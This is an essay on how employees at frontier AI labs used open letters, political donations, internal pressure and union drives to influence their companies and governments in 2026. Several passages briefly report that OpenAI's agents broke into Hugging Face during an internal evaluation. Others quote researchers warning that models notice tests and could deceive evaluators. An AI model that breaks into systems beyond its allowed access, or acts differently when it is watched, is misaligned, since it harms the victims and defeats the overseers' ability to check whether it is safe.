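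Leaders do not seem to have pressed people to sign. When OpenAI's executives wanted signatures in November 2023, more than 95 per cent of the staff signed. At Anthropic in 2026, about nine in ten employees did not sign a letter that their chief executive had signed. His signature may still explain why a much larger share of staff signed at Anthropic than at Google DeepMind, because it showed employees that signing was safe. Anthropic also attracts people who worry about safety, so it would probably have had the highest share of signers anyway.

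Outsiders have accused the companies of acting in their own interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A company in the lead benefits from rules that stop others from catching up. President Trump and his allies made a similar charge, according to Garekar (2026) in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

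The charge of self-interest fits Anthropic better than it fits the signatories as a whole. Meta was well behind the leaders, so rules that kept every company in its current position would have hurt it, but its chief scientist and dozens of its staff signed. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting companies police themselves. The labs' self-interest is therefore a poor argument against having rules, though it is a good reason not to let the labs write them.

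### Promises to slow down if others do

Labs could try to solve the assurance problem without a government by promising to slow down if their rivals do. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks labs' commitments, recommended conditional promises for any step that would hurt a lab and achieve little if it acted alone. It added that the lab should explain how it could get assurance that the others would follow. Without that explanation, the promise reveals little, because a lab that cares most about winning would make it too. The promise requires nothing of the lab until its condition is met, and it may persuade a rival to slow down.

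OpenAI made an unusual promise of this type in its 2018 charter. It would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, with the details left to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious enough. There is no public sign that it has ever acted on the promise, and in 2026 it was still competing with Anthropic, which Karpf thought was ahead.

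In September 2025 three activists, none of them lab employees, went on hunger strike. Guido Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and demanded that the company stop. Michael Trazzi and Denys Sheremet sat outside Google DeepMind's office in London and demanded only that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, state publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other major companies agreed to do the same. The statement would have committed DeepMind to nothing unless all of those companies agreed, but Hassabis did not make it while the strikers were there.

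Four months later, Hassabis told an interviewer at Davos that he would probably support a pause if every company and country joined it. That condition is much harder to meet than the strikers' because it includes countries. Hassabis was also giving an opinion rather than committing his company. No public evidence connects his answer with the hunger strikes.

Other executives went further in September 2026. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing its frontier models and hoped others would do likewise, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *美研究员发出“末日警告”，特朗普：一点不担心* (2026). On 12 September Amodei published an essay that named the staff letter's goal, "pacing the frontier", as his own. He set out three steps:

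1. Each lab gives outside evaluators continuous access to its work, much as employees have.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match it, and Musk also backed the call to slow down. The executives' earlier promises to slow down if others did lacked a way to check whether others had. The first step could provide one, through evaluators working inside each company. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. But Anthropic did not promise to slow down by any particular amount, and Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting the training of models.

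In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also relies on competition for staff to spread good practice between labs. He described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had made them choose it. He wrote that once a few had done so, those companies nearly always became more interested in the practice. This gives individual researchers some influence without a pledge or a letter. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) liked the idea but suspected that some candidates would praise whatever they thought Anthropic wanted to hear, giving rivals a false impression of what attracts staff. His larger objection was that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set this example, which encourages others to race too.

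### What governments and labs did next

Most of the US government's work on AI during the rest of the summer came from plans that were older than the letter. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order that led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent in edits to a draft in late July, according to Fortune (2026). The administration announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, and it met the labs the next day. That meeting came within a week of the letter, but it was part of the process that began with the June order.

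The government kept the framework secret. Five Democratic senators criticised its "unpredictable approach" and argued in a letter that evaluating frontier models properly required a law (U.S. Senate, 2026). On 9 September a coalition of advocates wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework; ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, released the letter. The senators and the advocates wanted clearer rules for reviewing models, which is a different request from the staff's.

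Trump rejected a slowdown. Asked about Amodei's proposal on 13 September, he conceded that the country could have guardrails but blamed "negative forces" for warning of "things that won't happen" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He wanted to keep America's lead over China. Within two days he called the risks a hoax and efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026).

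One commenter on Mowshowitz's July post had expected the letter to fail, arguing that open letters work when they put pressure on the signers' own management, as at OpenAI in 2023, and that the United States would not share control of a key military technology. Another commenter, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that such letters are useful because officials know how little they understand and need public support from experts before they can act. Trump's reaction fits the first commenter's prediction. The second commenter's claim is harder to test, since an official who wanted to act might have to wait for a different president.

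On 29 September Trump gathered the heads of the industry to sign a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. Amodei signed but called it only "a start". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves", and described the accord as Washington's response to a run of AI safety failures.

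The accord's outside evaluators resemble the ones Amodei had proposed 17 days earlier, so his essay may well have influenced the accord. The link to the staff letter is weaker. Its signers had said that companies could not slow down by themselves and needed governments to create a way to do it. In the accord, the government left the companies to regulate themselves and created no way to slow anyone down.

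The government came closest to the letter's request in its dealings with China. Before President Xi's visit in September, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which used the letter's title in its own, urged both governments to discuss the subject. During the visit, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is a governance tool in that it could help each side trust the other, but it does not limit how fast either country develops AI or let one check what the other is doing. Officials also had an obvious reason to want it after the summer's break-ins.

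If the letter influenced a lab, it most likely did so by helping to change Amodei's mind. He said he changed it because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because the Hugging Face break-in could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He did not list the letter as a reason, although he borrowed its name and linked to it. The signers had given executives a phrase that sounded less drastic than "pause" and had shown that many researchers at competing labs would put their names to it. That probably made Amodei's essay easier to publish and easier for Altman to support, but both men had talked about slowing development before the letter came out.

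By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei had proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside each lab. It would also set "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" and pace frontier development more generally. The speed limits address the automated research that the July signers had warned about. Mowshowitz supported Amodei's view that states should remain free to pass stricter laws, but still thought Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. Congress had passed no such law by early December.

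## Pressure from inside by researchers who are hard to replace

Trump could dismiss calls for a slowdown because he did not depend on the researchers making them, but a lab needs its best researchers to build the next model. They can therefore influence the lab without a letter, a pledge or an explicit threat to leave. They object in meetings, on the company's internal chat and in public, and executives who are afraid of losing them sometimes give way.

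Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, described a small group of elite researchers at OpenAI and other labs who had repeatedly clashed with their companies over strategy. According to Curi, any deal the labs made with the government or one another would also have to satisfy these researchers.

### Why nobody has to threaten to leave

Suppose a policy makes each of *m* objectors more likely to leave by *h*, and losing one of them costs the company *L*. The expected cost of the policy is then

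*m* × *h* × *L*,

and managers drop the policy if it is worth less to them than that. With 20 researchers, a rise of 5 percentage points and a loss of $100 million each, the expected cost is $100 million. In the earlier example of a letter with 4,000 signers, managers expected departures to cost $80 million. Twenty people can therefore worry a company more than 4,000, although none of the twenty has signed anything.

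These researchers also avoid much of the collective action problem. Each objector adds $5 million to the expected cost however few others speak up, so nobody has to guess whether enough colleagues will join. Complaining in a meeting is usually a smaller sacrifice for a researcher than refusing to work. If that sacrifice is 0.1 on the scale where success is worth 10, even a 1 per cent chance of changing the decision is reason enough to complain.

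The weakness is that managers have to guess *h*. If researchers object loudly and then stay, managers will guess lower next time. And an expected loss of $100 million may stop a political donation, but not the training of a model that could earn billions.

### What the pay figures show

In May 2024, Fortune (2024) reported pay packages of up to $10 million for experienced AI researchers. A year later, according to Curi, competition between the labs had pushed packages for the most sought-after people into the hundreds of millions.

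A researcher's pay is only a rough guide to how much a company would lose if they left, because the company would no longer have to pay them. It would lose whatever they were worth beyond their pay, the time needed to replace them, and any advantage a rival gained by hiring them. Still, companies would be unlikely to bid so high for researchers they could easily replace.

The form of researchers' pay also affects how easily they can leave. Fortune (2026) reported that Google and Meta had given researchers shares that, in some cases, they could turn into cash within months. A researcher who has already been paid gives up less by leaving. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff were still waiting for their share sale, which gave them a reason to save the company. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 should make it easier for its staff to leave, once they are free to sell their shares.

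Some researchers consider safety when choosing an employer. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he took much the same job at Anthropic. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep top researchers. This remark is stronger evidence coming from an investor than it would be from a safety researcher.

None of this shows that the people who object have the largest pay packages. Most of the OpenAI employees who have objected by name work on safety or alignment, and the company kept operating after it lost nearly half of its long-term safety researchers in 2024. Executives have not said which employees they were afraid of losing. The objectors may owe some of their influence to colleagues on capabilities work who agree with them and would be harder for OpenAI to replace.

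### The dispute over Leading the Future

OpenAI's staff had their clearest success in a dispute over political donations. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It launched in the summer of 2025 and promised, according to WIRED, to "oppose policies that stifle innovation". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, were among its main backers. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), the group said the couple would give $25 million in 2025 and another $25 million in 2026.

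Brockman said he was giving in a personal capacity, but some employees saw the money as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block regulation. They had reason to link the group to the company, because Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had advised on setting it up.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Gold reports in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs* that Lehane told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company would make no such donations, and told CNN that it wanted to keep control of its political spending. That left Brockman's gift as the most visible political money connected with OpenAI.

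Staff pressed Lehane at a tense meeting in May to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the super PAC, according to an employee cited in Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. OpenAI published a statement on 1 June. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal Slack messages, reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed the statement for employees that day.

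OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". It added that it had given nothing to any super PAC and did not direct Leading the Future. It also criticised astroturfing, or passing off a paid campaign as a popular one. The alignment researcher Jason Wolfe said he was happy with the statement. Another researcher, Shantanu Jain, was pleased that staff could now show it to people who work in Congress.

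OpenAI had left out Lehane's part in founding the super PAC. Nathan Leamer, who ran an affiliated group called Build American AI, had told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of his four funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future denied this. Days after the statement, Build American AI admitted that one of its contractors had been running fake accounts on X.

About ten days after the statement, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt "terrible about the fact that LTF [the group's initials] keeps reflecting on the company" and regretted that it had become a distraction for people at OpenAI. He had been thinking about "how to turn the ship on it", according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. He and his wife had given $25 million and had no plans to give more "at this time". He did not announce this publicly, and the New York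 Times revealed it on 30 September.

### Staff money on the other side

In July it emerged that seven current OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC formed partly to oppose Leading the Future. According to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026), research engineer Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe gave $200,000, and Wolfe and two other researchers gave $5,000 each. Cerón Uribe told WIRED he was worried that four years of safety research would go to waste unless it led to rules that held companies accountable.

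By the end of June the Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000, and its opponent, Leading the Future, had raised $75.8 million, roughly a hundred times as much. But American law makes large donors' names public, so the OpenAI employees who gave to the Alliance had told the company's president, their colleagues and everyone else where they stood. Other OpenAI staff gave directly to candidates who wanted stricter rules. The comparison in the title of Pho and Waldron (2026), *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, might well worry OpenAI's managers, because Anthropic would be an obvious place for these people to go.

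### Did staff stop the second payment?

The title of Lovely's article credits employees with forcing Brockman to back down, and the Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. The dates make the employees' role less certain. Leading the Future had expected the second $25 million by the end of March, but it had not arrived when staff met Lehane in May. Staff may have complained to Brockman earlier, or he may have had doubts of his own. He said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of the group's spending. The staff donations became public a month after his Slack message, too late to have prompted it.

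Yildirim emphasises the public backlash. Voters had turned against AI and data centres, and in September about a hundred Democratic campaign workers wrote a letter urging their party to refuse the super PAC's money. The letter and the Hugging Face break-in also came after Brockman's message, so they help to explain why he did not change his mind again, but not why he stopped paying.

The best evidence for staff influence is Brockman's written apology to employees, in which he gave the distraction to them as one of his two regrets. The other, the effect on OpenAI's reputation, would have troubled him even if every employee had kept quiet. The payment was already late, and staff probably caused it to be cancelled.

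The political effect was modest. Leading the Future kept the first $25 million. It spent about $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Bores narrowly lost a congressional primary in June. By then, Leading the Future had itself endorsed the RAISE Act. Transformer noted that the super PAC was caught between OpenAI, which was moving towards regulation, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who had given it $25 million each.

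### OpenAI changes sides on regulation

Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had also helped to move OpenAI from resisting state regulation to supporting it. The change took about five months and concerned these bills in particular:

| Bill | Main effect | OpenAI's position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Would have shielded AI companies from some liability for catastrophes | Supported it, then withdrew support |
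| Illinois SB 315 | Requires yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028 | Endorsed it |
| California SB 813 | Would set up a process for approving independent assessors of AI risk | Endorsed it on 9 September |
| California AB 1405 | Would make AI auditors register and meet standards of independence | Endorsed it on 9 September |

Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that SB 3444 was very weak and unlikely to pass, and OpenAI staff said they were disappointed that the company backed it. Within weeks OpenAI switched its support to SB 315, which is now law in Illinois. The law requires independent audits, which neither California nor New York does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It also makes large developers set up an anonymous channel for staff to report dangers and send monthly updates to whoever made the report. This protects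 employees who object, including those who had pushed OpenAI to switch bills.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a 2025 safety law, by requiring companies to promptly tell victims when their models break into the victims' systems. OpenAI also described itself as a supporter of SB 53. Nathan Calvin, who had tracked the company's dealings with the bill, found that "a little funny", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, including the two in the table. All four had already passed the legislature, so its support could influence only whether the governor signed them.

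An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that there was a lot of debate inside the company, but that its positions ultimately depended on "what we're seeing in our own technology". Lehane (2026) similarly wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI had reconsidered some bills because of a "recent jump in capabilities".

This is convincing for August and September, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. It is less convincing for Illinois, where the company changed sides within weeks in the spring. Political calculation fits that case better. SB 3444 was likely to fail, and Lehane hoped that several states would pass similar laws for Congress to copy. Sources close to the labs told Curi that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought that preventing harm might be only part of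 OpenAI's purpose in California.

The staff's account and the company's also overlap, because researchers measure what the models can do and tell executives what the results mean. One reason Lehane gave for urgency was an essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". A company that changes its policy because its chief scientist is alarmed is responding to both its technology and its staff.

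### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

The pressure at Anthropic began when Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and publicly attacked the company's safety practices. He had been there only four months, so Anthropic could probably have coped without him. But several colleagues endorsed his concerns and stayed in their jobs, which Curi called "a remarkable show of internal solidarity".

Companies can dismiss a former employee's criticism as out of date or resentful more easily than a current employee's, and punishing current employees would seem to confirm the complaint. The colleagues who spoke up also lowered the risk for others who agreed. In Granovetter's terms, Coxon acted first and these colleagues had the next-lowest thresholds. The cascade seems to have stopped there, as no wave of resignations followed.

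That month Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment at Anthropic, wrote that AI might wipe out humanity within ten years. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, places Dario Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier after Hubinger's post and presents it as part of the same alarm. The essay can be read as a partial answer to the critics, but the developments Amodei cited as his reasons had also alarmed his staff, so he could have reached the same view independently of the critics.

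After Anthropic's shares began trading in November, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Staff can now quote that promise back to him, but nobody outside the company can enforce it, and he did not specify how confident he would have to be.

### The dispute over unreleased models

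By late November the argument had moved to whether Anthropic and OpenAI could ever safely release their strongest internal models. *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models* (Farrell, 2026) quotes one researcher's fear that models much smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, had given a reason for this fear in September, when he wrote that models were becoming so good at noticing tests that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them". A model that can tell when it is being tested could pass every safety test and still be dangerous.

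Mills, whose report began the public discussion, wrote that employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during an internal evaluation supports this, so a promise not to release a model would address only part of what the staff feared.

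Neither Wright nor Farrell mentions a joint demand by the worried employees. The companies had taken some precautions, such as OpenAI's stricter requirements before a release, but both kept training more powerful models.

In May, the objectors had asked OpenAI to disown a super PAC, which it could do at almost no expense, and Brockman kept $25 million that the super PAC had expected from him. A lab that stopped training would risk its lead and much of its value, so its executives might accept losing many researchers before they agreed to stop. In November, the staff also disagreed about whether training had to stop at all. They spoke to reporters anonymously, so executives could not tell how many of them would leave, or which ones.

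### Who gave researchers a say?

Nobody elected these researchers, and labs value them for their technical skill, which doesn't guarantee good judgement about what the public needs. Some are also rich enough to have political influence of their own. Cerón Uribe gave at least $428,000 to two super PACs and three candidates, far more than most voters could afford. Hard-to-replace staff won't necessarily favour caution, either. Engineers who wanted fewer safety checks could use the same leverage to get them.

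Still, if researchers kept quiet, the decisions would fall to executives, who are also unelected. Brockman's $25 million was more than a hundred times what the seven employees gave. On the state bills, staff were urging OpenAI to accept rules made by elected legislators, which reduces the company's private power and, in the end, their own. The objection that researchers are unelected has more force when they stand between a company and a government. Curi reported that the researchers had complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. Whether that was good depends partly on one's view of the deal, but the researchers were not accountable to anyone for complicating it.

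Officials in Washington complain that the labs have become unreliable, opposing a proposal at one point and supporting it at another. A source close to the administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed and called OpenAI an incredible partner, citing the accord it had signed with Trump in September.

The complaint has some basis. An Illinois legislator who had counted on OpenAI's support for SB 3444 lost it within weeks. But OpenAI had also changed its position on SB 53, and public opinion can make executives change their minds as easily as pressure from staff can. A company could avoid some of these reversals by consulting its researchers before it takes a position. Nine months after Leading the Future launched, OpenAI staff were still asking what the company's relationship with the group was.

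The labs can also try to make dissent rarer. On 1 October, the day after the news about Brockman's donation, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

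## Unions at AI labs

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, and no union could take up their case because no frontier lab recognises one. Staff at Google DeepMind in London hope to win union recognition at their company, mainly so that they can refuse military work. The law may soon oblige DeepMind to bargain with them, though not necessarily about military work.

### What a union adds to a letter or a pledge

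A union keeps its members, officials and money between disputes, whereas people who sign a letter disperse afterwards, and the next organiser has to start again. Members pay dues, which can cover lawyers and strike pay. An employer that recognises a union must bargain with it, and the union represents everyone in a defined group of staff, called the bargaining unit, including those who never joined.

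In Britain, staff can win union recognition through a secret ballot, which works much like an assurance contract. The employer has to bargain only if the union wins, and no voter has to decide again whether to keep a promise. The law also provides an information escrow. To check that a union has enough members, an official compares its membership list with the employer's staff list and reports only the totals, so the employer doesn't learn who has joined.

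Voting to unionize requires almost no sacrifice, but it secures only talks with the employer. If the talks fail and the union calls a strike, each member has to decide whether to give up pay, and colleagues who keep working will also benefit from whatever the strikers win.

Employers and unions in Britain normally cannot enforce a collective agreement against each other in court unless they say in writing that it is legally binding. Its terms usually take effect by becoming part of each worker's contract, which the worker can enforce. A right to refuse certain projects could work this way, but a promise to stop selling AI to an army would be much harder to turn into an individual right.

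### The drive at Google DeepMind

DeepMind staff began organising in February 2025, after Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of reporting by WIRED. Their bid for union recognition became public a week after Google signed its Pentagon contract. Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026) reported on 5 May that 98 per cent of voters had backed it. But only staff who already belonged to the Communication Workers Union (CWU) could vote, so the result doesn't measure support among their colleagues.

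The CWU and a second union, Unite, asked DeepMind to recognise them jointly. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* listed what the staff wanted Google to do:

- Stop the Israeli and American militaries from using its AI.
- Restore its commitment not to build AI for weapons or surveillance.
- Create an independent body to oversee ethics.
- Let individuals refuse to work on projects for moral reasons.

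An employee quoted in WIRED's *Google DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Over Military AI Deals* expected staff to also ask for more openness about how customers use the products and some assurance about layoffs caused by automation. A researcher told Nolan that staff might regain leverage through a seat on the bodies that review ethics and deployments, or even on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

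Google refused to recognise the unions on 19 May but offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) noted that, under the recognition rules, the offer opened a negotiation window of 20 working days, which delayed any attempt to force recognition. Nearly six months passed before the unions took the next step.

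The two sides describe those months differently. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that management had left the matter to its personnel department, which treated it as an "administrative box-ticking exercise". A DeepMind spokesperson said the company had "acted in good faith from the outset" and had listened to both supporters and opponents of the union. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the independent tribunal that decides recognition disputes.

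The ballot had still not taken place when Steinhorn (2026) interviewed two of the drive's supporters for *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, published on 1 December. They hoped more than half the office would vote. They also thought managers had become wary of pushing too hard after Sofia Liguori, a researcher who had resigned over military work, publicised the lifelong non-disparagement clause in DeepMind's contracts. Supporters of a union may exaggerate how nervous their managers are, but DeepMind had reason to avoid another quarrel. Nolan (2026), in *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO*, linked the chief executive's departure in August to low morale, delayed models and a talent exodus.

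Reports differ on how many people the unions would represent. In May, Nolan gave a figure of around 1,000 and the CWU said over 1,000, while Steinhorn gives 1,200. Bot Mutiny says roughly 1,000 staff "in product-focused roles". If the bargaining unit covers only those roles, it may leave out some of the people who study long-term safety. Managers could be another point of dispute. The CWU's technology branch and the employer of the Wikimedia Foundation's British staff could not agree on whether to include them, and the committee had to intervene, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026).

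### From application to ballot

The Employment Rights Act 2025 made recognition easier to win. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Statutory Recognition*, a guide to applications received since 30 October 2026, describes these steps:

1. The union writes to the employer, which has 10 working days to reply. If the employer offers to negotiate, they have 20 more.
2. If that fails, the union applies to the committee. At least 10 per cent of the proposed bargaining unit must be members. Three committee members have 10 working days to accept or reject the application.
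3. The two sides have 20 working days to agree on the bargaining unit. If they can't, the committee decides within another 10.
4. If most of the unit are union members, the committee normally grants recognition without a ballot. Otherwise it announces a ballot, and the union has 10 working days to withdraw.
5. An independent person runs the ballot within 20 working days of being appointed. The union wins if most of those who vote say yes.
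6. The two sides agree on a procedure for bargaining, or the committee imposes one that a court can enforce.

The committee can extend most of these deadlines. If each stage in the DeepMind case took the standard time, the ballot would end in late February 2027, more than nine months after the unions first wrote to the company.

Until April 2026, a union also had to show at the start that most of the unit probably supported it. The CWU and Unite gathered signatures for this purpose in a separate drive across Google's UK offices, according to Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*. In the ballot, a union then needed a majority of voters and the votes of at least 40 per cent of the whole unit. The Central Arbitration Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026) confirms that the Act removed the initial test of support and the 40 per cent threshold.

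The rule change could decide the result at DeepMind. Suppose the unit has 1,200 people and 601 vote, which would just meet the organisers' hopes. The union would now win with 301 votes, or 25 per cent of the staff. Under the old rule it would have needed 480, about four fifths of those voting. A narrow win on a low turnout would make DeepMind bargain, but managers would know that most of the staff had not voted for the union and might not strike if it called on them to.

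Two further changes apply because the unions filed after 30 October. The committee counts the unit as it stood on the day of the application, so an employer can't dilute the union's support by hiring more people afterwards. Once the committee accepts the application, the union can ask for access to the workers without waiting for the ballot stage. From then on, neither side may threaten workers or pay them to vote a certain way. If an employer dismisses a union official to influence the outcome, the committee can grant recognition without a ballot.

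The unions could still lose at DeepMind. Workers at the games company Rockstar voted against a recognition deal in November, days after the launch of *Grand Theft Auto VI* (Kerr 2026, *Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal*). A defeat at DeepMind would stop the unions from applying again for substantially the same group of workers for three years, and by then AI might be doing much of the researchers' work.

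Before the committee accepts an application, an employer can also stop it by recognising another independent union for even one worker in the unit. On 2 November, Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google would let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices under a new right of access. There is no sign that Google has tried to use Prospect to block the other two unions.

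### Pay, hours and holidays

Even a clear win for the unions would not oblige DeepMind to bargain over most of the staff's demands. Statutory recognition requires an employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, unless both sides agree to cover more. When Google turned the unions down in May, it said it had declined to "bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday" but did not mention weapons, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Steinhorn reports that DeepMind now argues that staff can't use bargaining to decide which contracts or technologies they work on.

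DeepMind is right that the law doesn't compel it to discuss military contracts, but the union might give it a reason to. Google competes for researchers on pay, so it would probably dislike having to negotiate pay with a union. The union could offer to leave individual pay alone in return for a right to refuse projects. Even so, an employer only has to bargain in good faith, which can end without an agreement.

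British workers have tried to bargain over what their company makes before. In 1976, shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace who were facing job cuts drew up a plan for the company to make about 150 products, including heat pumps and kidney machines, instead of weapons. Management refused to negotiate over the plan. The stewards had strong unions and years of experience, neither of which DeepMind's staff have yet.

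### What a research strike would be

DeepMind staff in several countries have considered "research strikes". According to Computer Weekly, they would stop work likely to greatly improve core products such as the Gemini assistant. They could presumably continue other tasks, much as signers of the proposed walkout pledge could come to work and do only safety research. Such a strike would be hard to detect, because researchers can seldom predict which experiments will matter, and a manager can't easily tell a striker from someone whose ideas aren't working.

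A British union can call a strike without being recognised by the employer, but it must ballot the members concerned and give the employer notice. The strike must also concern a trade dispute, which the law defines as one that relates "wholly or mainly" to matters such as terms of employment, dismissals or the allocation of work. These matters go beyond pay, hours and holidays, so a union may be able to strike over something that the employer has no duty to bargain about.

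The courts have considered several similar cases. In 1977, broadcasting staff threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it might have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused. DeepMind's staff are asking for a similar term.

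A later ruling also helps the staff. In 2003 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed teachers to refuse to teach a disruptive pupil because the dispute was about what their jobs required them to do. But a judge in the same court had warned in 1982 that a union can't turn an unrelated grievance into a trade dispute merely by demanding a new clause in the contract. If Google showed that the staff's real aim was to end its work with Israel and the Pentagon, it might persuade a court to stop the strike.

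The table roughly summarizes the legal status of each demand. No court has ruled on any of them in a case involving an AI lab.

| Demand | Must Google bargain over it after statutory recognition? | Could the union lawfully strike over it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, hours and holidays | Yes | Yes |
| Protection from layoffs caused by automation | No | Yes |
| A right to refuse projects | No | Perhaps |
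| An independent ethics body | No | Doubtful |
| An end to military contracts | No | Probably not |

The right to refuse is therefore the staff's most promising ethical demand, but it would delay military work only if many people used it at the same time.

A lawful strike would still cost workers pay. An employer in Britain may withhold all the pay of people who do only part of their job, provided it makes clear that it won't accept partial work. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies could not withstand strikes because their systems need constant maintenance, but she did not think a strike was close. A research strike would slow down only the next model and leave maintenance running, so Google could withstand it for longer than a full stoppage.

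### How American law differs

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects American employees' "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection" even if they have no union, so a company generally can't dismiss two colleagues for complaining together about their hours. Complaints about a product are riskier. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes, because the leaflets did not mention their dispute over working conditions. In 1978 it ruled that the Act also protects workers who campaign on political questions that affect them as employees. An AI researcher who objects that automation threatens colleagues' jobs is therefore more likely to be protected than one who objects to an army's use of a model.

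The Act does not cover supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline or direct others. People who lead a team often count as supervisors, but not always. Most of the more than 20 directors and vice presidents who signed the April letter to Google's chief executive would fall outside the Act. The people a lab would find hardest to replace may therefore have the least legal protection.

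A recognised American union can bargain over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". This list is broader than the British one, but it doesn't cover most business decisions. The Supreme Court ruled in 1981 that a cleaning company did not have to bargain over its decision to drop a customer, only over the effects on the workers who lost their jobs. By the same reasoning, a lab probably wouldn't have to bargain over taking on the Pentagon as a customer or when to release a model.

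American strikers risk more than British ones. A US employer can't dismiss people for an ordinary lawful strike, but a 1938 Supreme Court decision allows it to hire permanent replacements and offer the strikers their jobs back only when vacancies arise. The law also doesn't protect partial strikes, in which people stay at work but refuse some tasks. DeepMind could lawfully dismiss a researcher in California on the first day of a partial research strike, while a colleague who walked out completely would have some protection.

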